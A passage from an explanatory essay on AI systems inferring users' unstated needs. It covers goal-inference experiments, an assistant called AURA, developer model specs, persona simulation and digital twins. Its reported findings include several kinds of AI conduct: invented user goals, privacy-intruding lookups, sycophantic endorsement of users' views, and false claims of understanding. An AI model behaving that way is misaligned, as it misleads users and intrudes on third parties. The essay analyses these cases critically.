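| Childsnack | 49% → 55% | 20% → 18% | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 37% → 52% | 31% → 32% | 66% → 57% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 48% → 60% | 22% → 21% | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 51% | 12% → 11% |

The models' success rate was much higher for individual hidden goals than for whole problems, partly because solving a problem requires finding every missing goal. If three goals are missing and a model has an independent 75% chance of finding each, it will find all three only 42% of the time. Which rate matters more depends on the task. A designer looking for ideas would find three-quarters of a customer's goals useful, but a chatbot that schedules a rent payment for the right date from the wrong account could still cause an overdraft.

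Asking questions helped Gemma solve more than three times as many problems in Blocksworld. In the other four domains, it found more of the hidden goals but solved hardly any more problems. Qwen solved more problems in Blocksworld but fewer in the other four. The main reason seems to be that both models added more goals the person didn't have. The share of answers with invented goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

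The models also received answers unlike a person's. Sikes and Sreedharan had another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, play the human and gave it the full list of goals. It often recited the list, which left nothing to infer. At other times, it gave false information or denied that any goals were missing. A bank customer would be much better at explaining why the payment should wait until the end of the month, but might not think to mention the credit card. The experiment shows that extra information can help some models in some domains, but it's a poor guide to how much they would learn by questioning people.

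None of the models asked a question unless told to. I would be careful with this result too, because the prompt told them to name the person's goals, so a model that did so was following its instructions. The models were also fairly small, and anyone can download them.

Better evidence on this comes from larger models. For *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 256 conversations in which a user sets four tasks, such as checking the weather or making slides, and often leaves out details. The missing details are usually earlier in the conversation, but for some tasks the assistant has to ask for them. GPT-5 handled only 32% of the tasks that required asking correctly, compared with 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52% for an early reasoning version of Gemini 2.0. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Still, the model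 that matched people in the inspection game was bad at noticing when it needed to ask, so a model with one of these skills may lack the other.

### "Where is Lin Wei?"

Users sometimes leave out why they are asking a question. Someone who asks where a colleague is, for example, may want to know whether she is free to talk. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that tries to infer such needs before it answers. They tested it in a simulated town with five characters. The characters' locations and activities are public, but their moods, availability, unspoken goals and beliefs about each other are private, and the assistant can learn these only by looking them up.

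Suppose the user asks "Where is Lin Wei?" while Lin Wei is in the café. AURA lists what the user might really want to know, such as whether Lin Wei is free to chat or taking a break. It then estimates the gap between the literal question and the real need on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap is below 0.2, AURA doesn't search, while larger gaps allow more searches. Here the gap is 0.6, which allows three searches, but AURA stops after two because it has learned that Lin Wei is busy and can tell the user so.

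Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 questions of this kind, each with a hidden need, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well they covered that need. AURA averaged 0.804. An assistant that could make the same searches but didn't first infer the need scored 0.733, and one that answered only from public information scored 0.223. Most of AURA's improvement over the assistant limited to public information therefore came from the searches, while inferring the need first added 0.07.

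The improvement depended on the type of need, at 0.29 for questions about whether someone was available but only 0.07 for questions about mood. On questions labelled "latent goal", AURA did worse than the simpler assistant by 0.09. The label seems to refer to what another character privately wants, which isn't quite the same as a user's own unstated goal. Even so, this is a weak result for a system designed to find hidden needs. In one failure, AURA used all its searches on one character and missed what the user wanted.

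AURA's detailed guesses about the need may not be what improved its results. A simpler version scored 0.827, slightly better than the full system, even though it used the gap only to limit the number of searches and ran them in a fixed order. The size of the gap was also a poor predictor of how much the searches would help. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the inference is useful mainly for deciding whether to search.

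Another problem with the scores is that GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own. The improvement also appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote the answers, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. But when eight people compared AURA's answers with the simpler assistant's, they had no significant preference on three of four qualities and rated AURA lower on factual accuracy.

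AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, which could explain both results. An answer that covers whether Lin Wei is free, what mood she is in and whether this is a good time to interrupt is more likely than a short one to include the hidden need, whatever it is, but it also has more room for mistakes. The score rewards an assistant for covering many possible needs and has no penalty for wasting the user's time. Similarly, the similarity scores in the charger study were higher for readers who spread their ratings around.

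The researchers also chose the hidden needs themselves. In an office, some people who ask where Lin Wei is just want to know where she is, perhaps because they have a parcel for her.

### When is a question worth asking?

Asking takes the user's time, but so does a wrong guess. Suppose someone asks an assistant which portable charger to buy, and the assistant estimates a 66% chance that they mainly want to be organised and a 34% chance that they mainly want to feel safe. Returning the wrong charger would take the user 20 minutes, while answering a question would take one minute.

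- If the assistant guesses, the expected cost is 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 minutes.
- If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is 1 minute.
- If it asks but still has a 20% chance of being wrong afterwards, the expected cost is 1 + 0.20 × 20 = 5 minutes.

The assistant should ask in this case, even if the answer might not be clear. But suppose the user only wants a list of chargers to look at, and a bad list costs two minutes because they can simply ask for another. Guessing then costs an average of 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to answer even a perfect question. In general, a question is worth asking if

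drop in the chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of the question

This is a simple form of value-of-information analysis, which Li, Liu and colleagues mention as a possible replacement for the limits they set by hand. It explains why the bank's chatbot should check before it moves any money, while an assistant that suggests films can usually suggest one without asking.

Asking questions can also raise the chance of a mistake. Qwen solved 52% of the Rovers problems before asking questions and 37% afterwards, so it would have done better not to ask, even if answering took the user no effort. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't measure that effort. Mistral Small asked an average of six questions per problem, and few people would answer that many for a small purchase such as a charger.

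What the assistant asks matters as much as whether it asks. "Do you want to feel safe?" is nearly useless because almost everyone would say yes. "Is this for every day or for emergencies?" is much better because people with different goals will tend to answer it differently. For the same reason, some remarks in a comment shift a Bayesian guess and others don't. The second question is also easier to answer because it is about a task rather than a psychological need.

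An assistant can often avoid choosing between guessing and asking by stating its guess. It could recommend a charger and add that it has assumed the user wants one for emergencies. Reading this takes a few seconds, and a user who wants something else can say so. A hidden guess is riskier because the user can't correct it, and the model might guess differently if given the same message again.

A guess can be unwelcome even when the user can see it. If an assistant assumes that a woman travelling alone is afraid, it may fill its answer with safety advice she didn't ask for. The assumption might come from a stereotype, as in the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated, and she could reasonably be annoyed even if it was right. If the assistant asked what she needs the charger for, she could bring up safety herself.

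Asking is usually better for privacy too, because users can decide how much to reveal. An assistant that infers needs from old messages or other apps takes that decision away from them. It may also intrude on other people's privacy. To find out whether the user could talk to Lin Wei, AURA looked up private information about her without her consent.

A more selective assistant can reduce this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested 30 factual questions that the assistants could answer without using certain forbidden searches. AURA never made a forbidden search, while the ordinary assistant that searched as it went along did so 25.6% of the time. Their accuracy was about the same. In these cases the question was close to what the user needed, so AURA mostly left private information alone. But a rule against certain searches doesn't help when the user wants the private information itself.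 Then the assistant has to consider whether Lin Wei would mind, which the score for covering the user's needs doesn't measure.

### What developers ask of their models

The major developers tell their models to look beyond the literal request. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This roughly fits the calculation above, since deleted files are hard to replace. But the model must decide when a question is appropriate, and models often decided poorly in the conversations that Yu and colleagues built.

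OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should be "working to understand the user's goals" but should not steer users with an agenda of their own. These two requirements can conflict. For example, an assistant might infer that a customer needs more contact with friends and recommend a different phone for that reason. The assistant might be trying to serve the customer's goals, but the customer might feel pushed.

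Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, write that helpfulness should reflect care for users' "deep interests and intentions", which differs from following instructions naively or pleasing the user. They also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

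These instructions are difficult to follow together because Claude has to form a view of what a person needs, since it can't care for deep interests it hasn't identified, without substituting that view for the person's own. Stating its guess openly or asking a question seems the most natural way to do both. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against fixed rules about needs. They fear that if developers trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotions came up, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

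These documents show only how the developers want their models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### What people like and what helps them

Asking users what they want has a limit, because people don't always want what would help them. This matters most when someone is upset. A person who has argued with a friend may want an assistant to agree that the friend behaved terribly. But if they need a close relationship, agreement could feel good and make things worse.

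Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this kind of agreement in replies to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then rated the replies for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

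- Soothing means comforting the person, for example by treating their feelings as understandable.
- Reframing means offering another way to look at the situation.
- Endorsing means agreeing with the person's explanation of events or their moral judgment of others.

For the person who quarrelled with a friend, "That sounds really painful" would be soothing, "Could she have been having a bad week?" would be reframing, and "She obviously doesn't respect you" would be endorsing.

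Replies written in the role of a friend or a therapist were more soothing than replies written without instructions. But the friend endorsed the writer's view more and reframed it less, while the therapist did the opposite. The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to agree with the writer's explanation of events, and 7 points more likely to agree with their moral judgment. This extra agreement was easy to overlook because the friend's replies didn't become more emotional.

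Chi and colleagues showed some of the replies to 94 adults without clinical training, who rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful (averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A majority of these raters noticed only 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had agreed on. A developer who relied on such ratings to improve a model could miss that it had started to endorse more.

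The study shows that people can find two replies equally helpful even when the replies push them in different directions, but it doesn't show that the therapist's replies were better for anyone. Nobody checked how the people who wrote the posts would have felt later, and the raters were reading about somebody else's troubles. Endorsing can also be the right response. If the friend did behave terribly, suggesting that she had a bad week might make the writer feel that nobody believed them. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = 0.40), so some of what the others "missed" may be open to dispute.

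Offering solutions too early is another way to misjudge what someone needs. In the simulated conversations where GPT-5.4 rated support for autonomy, competence and relatedness, the people seeking help had just learned that a close relative had dementia. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, point out that someone under acute stress can take in very little, so crisis support normally starts with listening. The four chatbots instead used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many words as the person they were advising, and all of them sometimes proposed solutions before exploring the situation. Mistral Medium did this about four times per conversation, and the others once or less.

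Mistral Medium's replies also contained nearly three false claims of understanding per conversation, while those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 contained none. Telling a frightened daughter "I know exactly what you're going through" is a guess about her state of mind that leaves her no room to correct it. Counsellors often use a more tentative form, such as "It sounds as though you're worried about coping alone". If the guess is wrong, she can say what she is actually worried about without having to answer a direct question.

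Models played the advice-seekers and counted the mistakes, so the study is weak evidence about what would help a real family. It is stronger evidence about the chatbots' habits, because the word counts don't depend on interpretation. A real daughter might also have wanted solutions straight away. An assistant could ask, in one short question, whether she wants practical advice now or would rather talk first. The assistant would then know what she prefers, but only a study that followed people over time could show whether those who got what they asked for were better off.

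## If a model can name people's needs, can it stand in for them?

Asking people what they need takes time and money, so some researchers and companies ask a language model instead. They give it a persona, which is a description of a real or invented person, and have it answer survey or interview questions as that person. This requires more of a model than naming a need, and people can easily assume that a model that does one well also does the other well.

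Three claims need to be kept separate: that a model can describe a person's state, that it can answer as the person would (simulation), and that it has such a state itself. In their survey, Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between measuring people, simulating people and measuring models, and they warn that each needs its own standards.

None of the three claims follows from another, as the charger's owner shows. A model could correctly describe the owner as wanting to feel safe, then wrongly predict that they would pay $20 more for a bigger battery. A spreadsheet of the owner's old answers could predict next week's answers very well without describing any reason for them. A model playing the owner might write that it dreads getting stranded, but it has no phone and can't be stranded. The owner does have the need, but might be unable to describe it or to predict their own answers.

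Most of the research is about simulating people. Simulated people can resemble real ones in their average answers, in how their answers to different questions correlate, or individually, with each simulated person answering like a particular real person.

### The pattern of answers to a questionnaire

People who say they feel free to choose what they do usually also say their decisions reflect what they want. Psychologists use factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together like this, and they call what each group seems to measure a factor.

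Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond words*, had GPT-4o answer questionnaires on needs and values as invented people. The details here come from a summary, also titled *Beyond Words*, by Symanto, a company that sells psychological analysis of conversations. The 7,290 personas combined gender, life stage, education, income, cultural background and Big Five traits. Each answered 24 questions about how far their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were satisfied or frustrated. If satisfaction and frustration are separate for each need, there should be six factors. GPT-4o's answers formed those six, with every question in the expected group.

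GPT-4o's training data presumably included material about this questionnaire, so the researchers also wrote questions about two needs that the questionnaire doesn't cover, excitement and transcendence (connection to something larger than oneself). The answers again formed a clean pattern, now with ten factors. GPT-4o can't have copied this result from published studies, but a model could have sorted the new questions by meaning because the ideas in them were already familiar.

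Chulvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has "implicit theories" about how people with given characteristics would answer. Such theories can be consistent and still be wrong. According to Symanto, the personas' cultural background made almost no difference to their needs and values, and female and non-binary personas leaned towards caring values, a pattern the researchers call benevolent sexism.

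Real people's answers may not form six distinct groups. Murphy, Watts and colleagues, in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales*, argue that the questionnaire probably doesn't measure frustration separately, and a 2025 replication also found three needs, each running from frustrated to satisfied. But *Basic psychological needs satisfaction* supports the six factors with data from 76,597 people. If Murphy and colleagues are right, GPT-4o's answers fit the standard six-factor account better than people's answers do. *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* found a similar pattern for personality. When GPT-4 played real individuals, its answers had a more distinct factor structure than theirs.

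A model can produce a sensible pattern of answers even when it isn't assigned a person to play. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 13 statements about how useful Amazon's product recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. The four models tested gave nearly the same answers every time, which left too little variation to analyse. So the researchers picked a statement at random and filled in a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the other statements in random order, given all the previous answers each time.

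The answers generally passed the usual validity tests, though those from Meta's older LLaMA-2 fell short on one. Li, Lin and colleagues see this as support for using such tests to study models' psychological reasoning. But the "respondents" differed only because of random numbers and random ordering. If the random answer is that recommendations are very enjoyable, a model can keep its other answers consistent with that, and the expected factors will appear. The answers didn't represent a real person's views, so they couldn't be checked for accuracy.

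Simulated people often look too simple in their social and political attitudes, which are indirect evidence about needs. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with Americans' answers to 52 questions and found that the models distorted how beliefs relate to one another. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared two models with 12,442 Europeans on 15 questions, using a measure that equals 15 if all the answers vary independently and 1 if they all move together. The Europeans scored 9.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.0 and GPT-5-mini 5.3, which means that a few of a simulated person's opinions predict the rest better than a real person's do.

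### Averages and experimental effects

Many experiments study groups rather than individuals. For example, a researcher might want to know whether reading about stranded travellers makes people care more about safety on average. The researcher could find out from simulated participants even if none of them resembled a real person.

The largest replication described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) covered 156 randomly selected studies in psychology and management. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They did worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives GPT-4's range as 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. For example, a model is more likely to reproduce a finding that a reminder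 raises concern about safety than a finding that it does so only for people travelling alone.

Models also find effects that people don't show. In the same 156 studies, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in humans. Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas on simulated participants, and 50 of those ideas would work in a human study. At these rates, about 41 of the good ideas and 42 of the bad ones would produce a significant result. A positive result would be right about half the time, which is no better than the odds before running the simulation.

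This example is probably too pessimistic, since both rates are maximums and may come from different models. Some of the human studies may also have missed real effects. But the 81% means very little until we know how often the same model outputs yes when the correct answer is no.

Models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes. One reason may be that their answers vary less than people's, as they did in the predictions about adolescents. If a reminder raises ratings by 0.3 points and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is 0.3. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same increase gives a standardised effect of 0.6.

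Larger and newer models usually do better. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business operations. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 reproduced three of the nine results, and the largest reproduced seven. Nearly every model failed on at least one experiment, most often one about how waiting times affect what people buy. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that training on a particular domain also makes simulated populations significantly more realistic.

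### A matching group with the wrong people in it

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why predicting averages well reveals little about individuals. Randomly reassigning the simulated answers to different people could leave the overall distribution and the effect of the experiment unchanged, but the answers would contain no information about the people they were reassigned to.

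Suppose six travellers rate their need for security from 1 to 5, three of them after a reminder of getting stranded. Each traveller also has a digital twin, a model told to answer as that person, which gives its own rating.

| Traveller | Reminder | Own rating | Twin's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | No | 1 | 3 |
| Ella | No | 2 | 1 |
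| Farid | No | 3 | 2 |

The twins get the averages exactly right, at 4 with the reminder and 2 without it, so they also get the effect right. They get the spread right too. But within each group, the correlation between the travellers' ratings and their twins' is −0.5. A company that used the twins to find its most anxious customer would pick Ana, who was the least anxious of those who got the reminder.

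The correlation across all six travellers is as high as 0.4 only because the reminder raised everyone's ratings. As with the interviews of firefighters and students, researchers have to check the correlation within each group.

Questionnaire structure also doesn't show whether the answers are right for each person. If Ana and Ben swapped their completed questionnaires, both would have the wrong answers, but each questionnaire would be as consistent as before and the factor analysis wouldn't change.

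A uniform error is easier to fix than a wrong ranking. If every twin rated security one point too high, the travellers would still be in the right order, and the company could ask a few real people, find the error and subtract it. It can't correct the twins in the table that way, because they put the travellers in the wrong order.

### Replicas of particular people

A digital twin is usually an ordinary language model with a long prompt about one person, rather than a separately trained model. A prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human." The person's earlier answers follow, and the model should treat them as evidence, not as a script to copy.

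The best-known test, by Park and colleagues, used interviews with 1,052 people. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency after two weeks. If a twin matches 68% of someone's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the twin's normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour:

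| What the model knew about the person | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.74 |
| Interview | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 |

These impressive scores should be compared with the first row, where knowing little more than someone's age, sex and background was enough to score 0.74. The interview closed about a third of the gap between 0.74 and the person's own consistency, and adding survey answers closed a little under half. The twins scored lower on economic games, at 0.66, so they were better at predicting what people say than what they do with money.

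A second project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of 2,058 Americans from more than 500 answers each. Wang and colleagues report that the twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of the people's consistency with their own answers, and that the twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the project tested.

A digital twin can score high accuracy without any information about the person it represents. Suppose 90 out of 100 people say they like their phone charged before a trip, and people repeat their answer 95% of the time when asked again. A twin that always says yes has a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, but can't identify any of the ten people who disagree. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore reports correlations alongside accuracy. One correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish between people on a given question.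 Another measures how well a twin reproduces one person's pattern of high and low answers, which is easier when most people share the same pattern.

Models look much worse when measured by correlations between people. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies, published by Peng and colleagues in 2026, in which the answers of twins built from rich data about individuals had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the real people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. More data about each person made the differences between twins more realistic but didn't enable the twins to reproduce individual answers.

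Suchecki and Florès investigated where models lose the differences between individuals. They gave two models profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the models' answers with each person's own. They also estimated how people with each profile would answer on average.

| Who answered | Correlation with the profile's typical answer | Correlation with the actual person |
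|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| The people themselves | 0.44 | (1) |

The models gave more typical answers than the real people did. For example, if a profile describes a cautious retired teacher in Portugal who values security, a model answers like the average such teacher and misses the actual teacher's individual opinions.

A calculation suggests that the models' answers reflected almost nothing about these people beyond their profiles. If a model uses only the profile, its correlation with the person's answers should roughly equal its correlation with the typical answer times the typical answer's correlation with the person's answers. That gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the actual 0.28 and 0.26. The typical answer's correlation of 0.44 was higher than either model's, but it had the advantage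 of being based on other people's answers to the same questions.

The models also relied too heavily on the profile, especially on personal values. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers but produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. Removing the most important attribute for each question didn't fix this, because the next most important usually took over. Running the models again didn't help either, because the random differences between runs were only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the profile couldn't explain.

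These profiles were lists of attributes, so the study can't tell us how much an interview would add. But Wang and colleagues found the same problem with the much more detailed Twin-2K-500 twins. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and asked how many human participants the twins could save. At best, with unlimited free predictions that correlate at r with people's answers,

participants needed with twins = (1 − r²) × participants needed without them

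With a correlation of 0.2, a study that needed 1,000 people would still need 960. Reducing the requirement to 500 would take a correlation of about 0.71. Wang and colleagues found that newer models and more information about each person improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

All of this evidence about needs is indirect, since most of the questions were about attitudes, personality or choices. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* describes a closer test, in which a model reads a person's interview and predicts their answers to a questionnaire on why they exercise. A similar study of the thirteen needs should also score each twin against other people's answers, which the charger study did not do.

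### Does a prompt that reproduces a choice reveal the motive?

Simulation might still help explain behaviour. Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, looked for prompts that make GPT-4o play economic games as people do, then examined the prompts for clues to people's motives. Their human data came from 68,779 players, mostly students, in five games. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of an imaginary $100 to give to somebody else.

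The method works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the rules and a choice that players made, such as giving nothing. It writes a prompt describing a person who would do this, with instructions not to mention the game or give away the choice.
2. GPT-4o plays the game ten times with that prompt.
3. If its most common choice is different from the target, GPT-4o revises the prompt, up to three times.
4. Another program selects and weights the prompts until the mixture produces the same spread of choices as the human players.

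One early prompt meant to make GPT-4o give nothing described a strategic decision-maker who seeks the highest benefit, but GPT-4o often gave away $1. A revised prompt about an "uncompromising negotiator" reduced this to zero. With the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, GPT-4o made only a narrow range of choices, but the 10,696 prompts together produced all the choices people made. Words in the prompts, such as "generous" or "cautious", explained 39% to 67% of the variation in GPT-4o's choices, depending on the game.

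The prompts reliably change GPT-4o's behaviour, and we can read the reasons they give it. Claiming that people who gave nothing were uncompromising negotiators is a much bigger step. A player who gives $50 may care about fairness, want to look fair, or have left the on-screen slider near the middle to finish a class exercise. A prompt describing any of these could lead GPT-4o to give $50. As Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, different motives can explain the same behaviour.

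Matching the whole distribution of players' choices doesn't show what motivated them. If every player had rolled dice to decide how much to give, the program could still find a mixture of "selfish", "fair" and "generous" prompts that reproduced the results, though nobody had acted on any of those motives. When a method would fit the data whatever the players' motives were, its fit isn't evidence for particular motives.

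Xie, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" that motives and behaviour are connected in people as they are in the model. They still think the method offers some insight, because the model learned from human writing, the prompts match motives that researchers had already proposed, and the method groups the games sensibly. For example, it puts an investment game near one about opening boxes that may contain a bomb, as both involve risk. Their earlier abstract said that the method could "infer (decipher)" human motivations, while the July 2025 version calls it a first step towards doing so.

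These are good reasons to think that GPT-4o has learned how people usually explain such choices. But the researchers themselves start from the premise that people give confused and biased accounts of why they act. If many of the explanations in GPT-4o's training data were wrong, the prompts may repeat the same mistakes.

A stronger test would use the inferred motive to predict something new. If a player gives $50 out of fairness, they should give about as much when nobody can find out, but if they want to look fair, they should give less. Researchers could also infer a motive from one game and predict the same person's choices in another. The existing data aren't well suited to this because they contain 82,057 plays by 68,779 people, so at least four in five people played only one game.

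### Telling a model how someone reasons

Persona prompts mostly say who someone is. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead told models how the person changes their mind, using equations from psychology and economics. One of these modifies Bayes' rule:

posterior is proportional to likelihood^β × prior^α

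When α and β are both 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Someone with a β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with an α below 1 gives too little weight to what was probable beforehand. In the charger example, the remark about getting stranded raised the probability of the safety goal from 0.34 to 0.84. For a reader with a β of 0.5, it would rise only to 0.62.

The researchers tested this with criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model played the court, received the evidence in three rounds and updated its belief that the defendant was guilty. Large models could roughly follow four rules when the prompt described them, but small models couldn't. Training the small models to follow the rules reduced their errors by 26.5% in settings they hadn't seen.

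This improves simulations by making their assumptions explicit. A company could test a sales message on simulated customers who ignore evidence and on others who overreact to it, instead of relying on a label like "a sceptical customer", which can be interpreted in different ways. The researchers also found that small models became more persuasive when trained on varied decision-makers instead of perfectly Bayesian ones. But they measured how well the models followed the equations, not how well they matched particular people. To simulate the charger's owner, someone would still have to find out the owner's α and β, and the equation does not describe what the owner wants.

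### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users can be useful without being right about everyone, which is the best argument for them. A designer can use them to list 20 possible reasons for buying a charger, then check the promising ones with customers. Ruling out a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, and the list may include a good one that nobody on the team had considered.

A team can also pilot a survey on simulated respondents before paying 1,000 people to answer it, and might discover that "Is your charger reliable?" could refer to the charger's battery or its cable. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tested personas built from people's past answers to a survey panel and concluded that they are most useful for designing surveys. Simulating respondents is also cheap. According to Symanto, the study with 7,290 personas cost $120.

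Group-level predictions can be good enough for some business decisions too. Suchecki and Florès cite work with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The model answered in words, and software converted each answer to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting rankings of how much people wanted to buy the products reached about 90% of the reliability of repeated human surveys. Even without understanding individual customers, a company choosing three ideas out of 20 for further testing could save a lot of money this way.

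Simulated users can also be more engaging than the written profiles that design teams often prepare and then ignore. In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi, 2025), eight professional designers talked to "Alice", a restaurant owner played by GPT-4 with a voice interface. They interviewed her, developed ideas with her and asked for her feedback on a prototype. The designers liked how quickly they got information and ideas, but worried that her answers were biased and too positive. They wanted to use her to supplement real users, not replace them.

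Defenders of simulation don't have to claim that models have human minds. In Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study*, a researcher who is optimistic about simulation says that matching human decisions "does not mean they think like humans". That position is reasonable, because a model's predictions of people's decisions can be useful even if it doesn't think as people do.

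Critics reply that simulations are least reliable where they would be most useful. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. A company has little reason to simulate reactions to an ordinary charger when it can read thousands of reviews. It would rather know how people will react to a new kind of product, for which the model has the least relevant training data.

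Checking a model against known results helps only partly. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some human studies and then use it to simulate new ones, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls "validate-then-simulate". If a model reproduces 50 old studies, that is some evidence that it will get a similar new study right. But judging whether the new study is similar enough requires knowledge about people that the simulation was supposed to provide.

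Critics can also question using simulation to generate ideas. If personas from different cultures give almost the same answers, a pilot could miss the people whose needs the company understands least. If Alice likes every prototype, her approval doesn't help a designer choose between them. A team may also stop talking to customers once it has a fluent substitute, even if everyone agreed to treat it as a first draft.

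The critics are right about individuals and new situations, and their warnings about piloting are a good reason to include some real people from the start. But simulated users may still be useful for finding confusing questions or suggesting hypotheses, because a person can check those directly. A team can ask its colleagues whether "reliable" is ambiguous, but checking a simulated customer's need for security requires finding the real customer.

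### Do models have motives and beliefs of their own?

A model could simulate people very well or very badly whether or not it has needs of its own. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two rounds. The models tended to give coding tasks high ratings, and they gave counting to a billion a low one.

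The ratings were also consistent with the models' behaviour. Models tended to choose the task they had rated higher in a separate session, and higher ratings were moderately correlated with better work. When models were told in a prompt that effort would make no real difference, they reported less motivation and did worse work.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but say that the ratings don't imply any inner experience. Even the claim about behavior may overstate the results, because a model could have learned from human writing that people find counting boring, and it may give higher ratings to tasks that it does well. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is also close to asking for a worse answer. Deci and Ryan define a need as something whose absence harms growth and well-being, and these experiments didn't test whether a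 model can be harmed in that way.

The evidence for beliefs is stronger, at least if we judge beliefs by what they predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models cases such as a patient who might have kidney disease and asked about each one in 16 ways. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers tried to explain all of a model's answers to a case with a single number, its degree of belief. For the most capable models, this number explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers that had not been used to estimate it.

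Some philosophers think a system has a belief if assuming it does predicts its actions well enough. On that view, these models have beliefs. Other philosophers would require more, and Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle the question. Either way, believing that a patient is probably ill is very different from needing something oneself.
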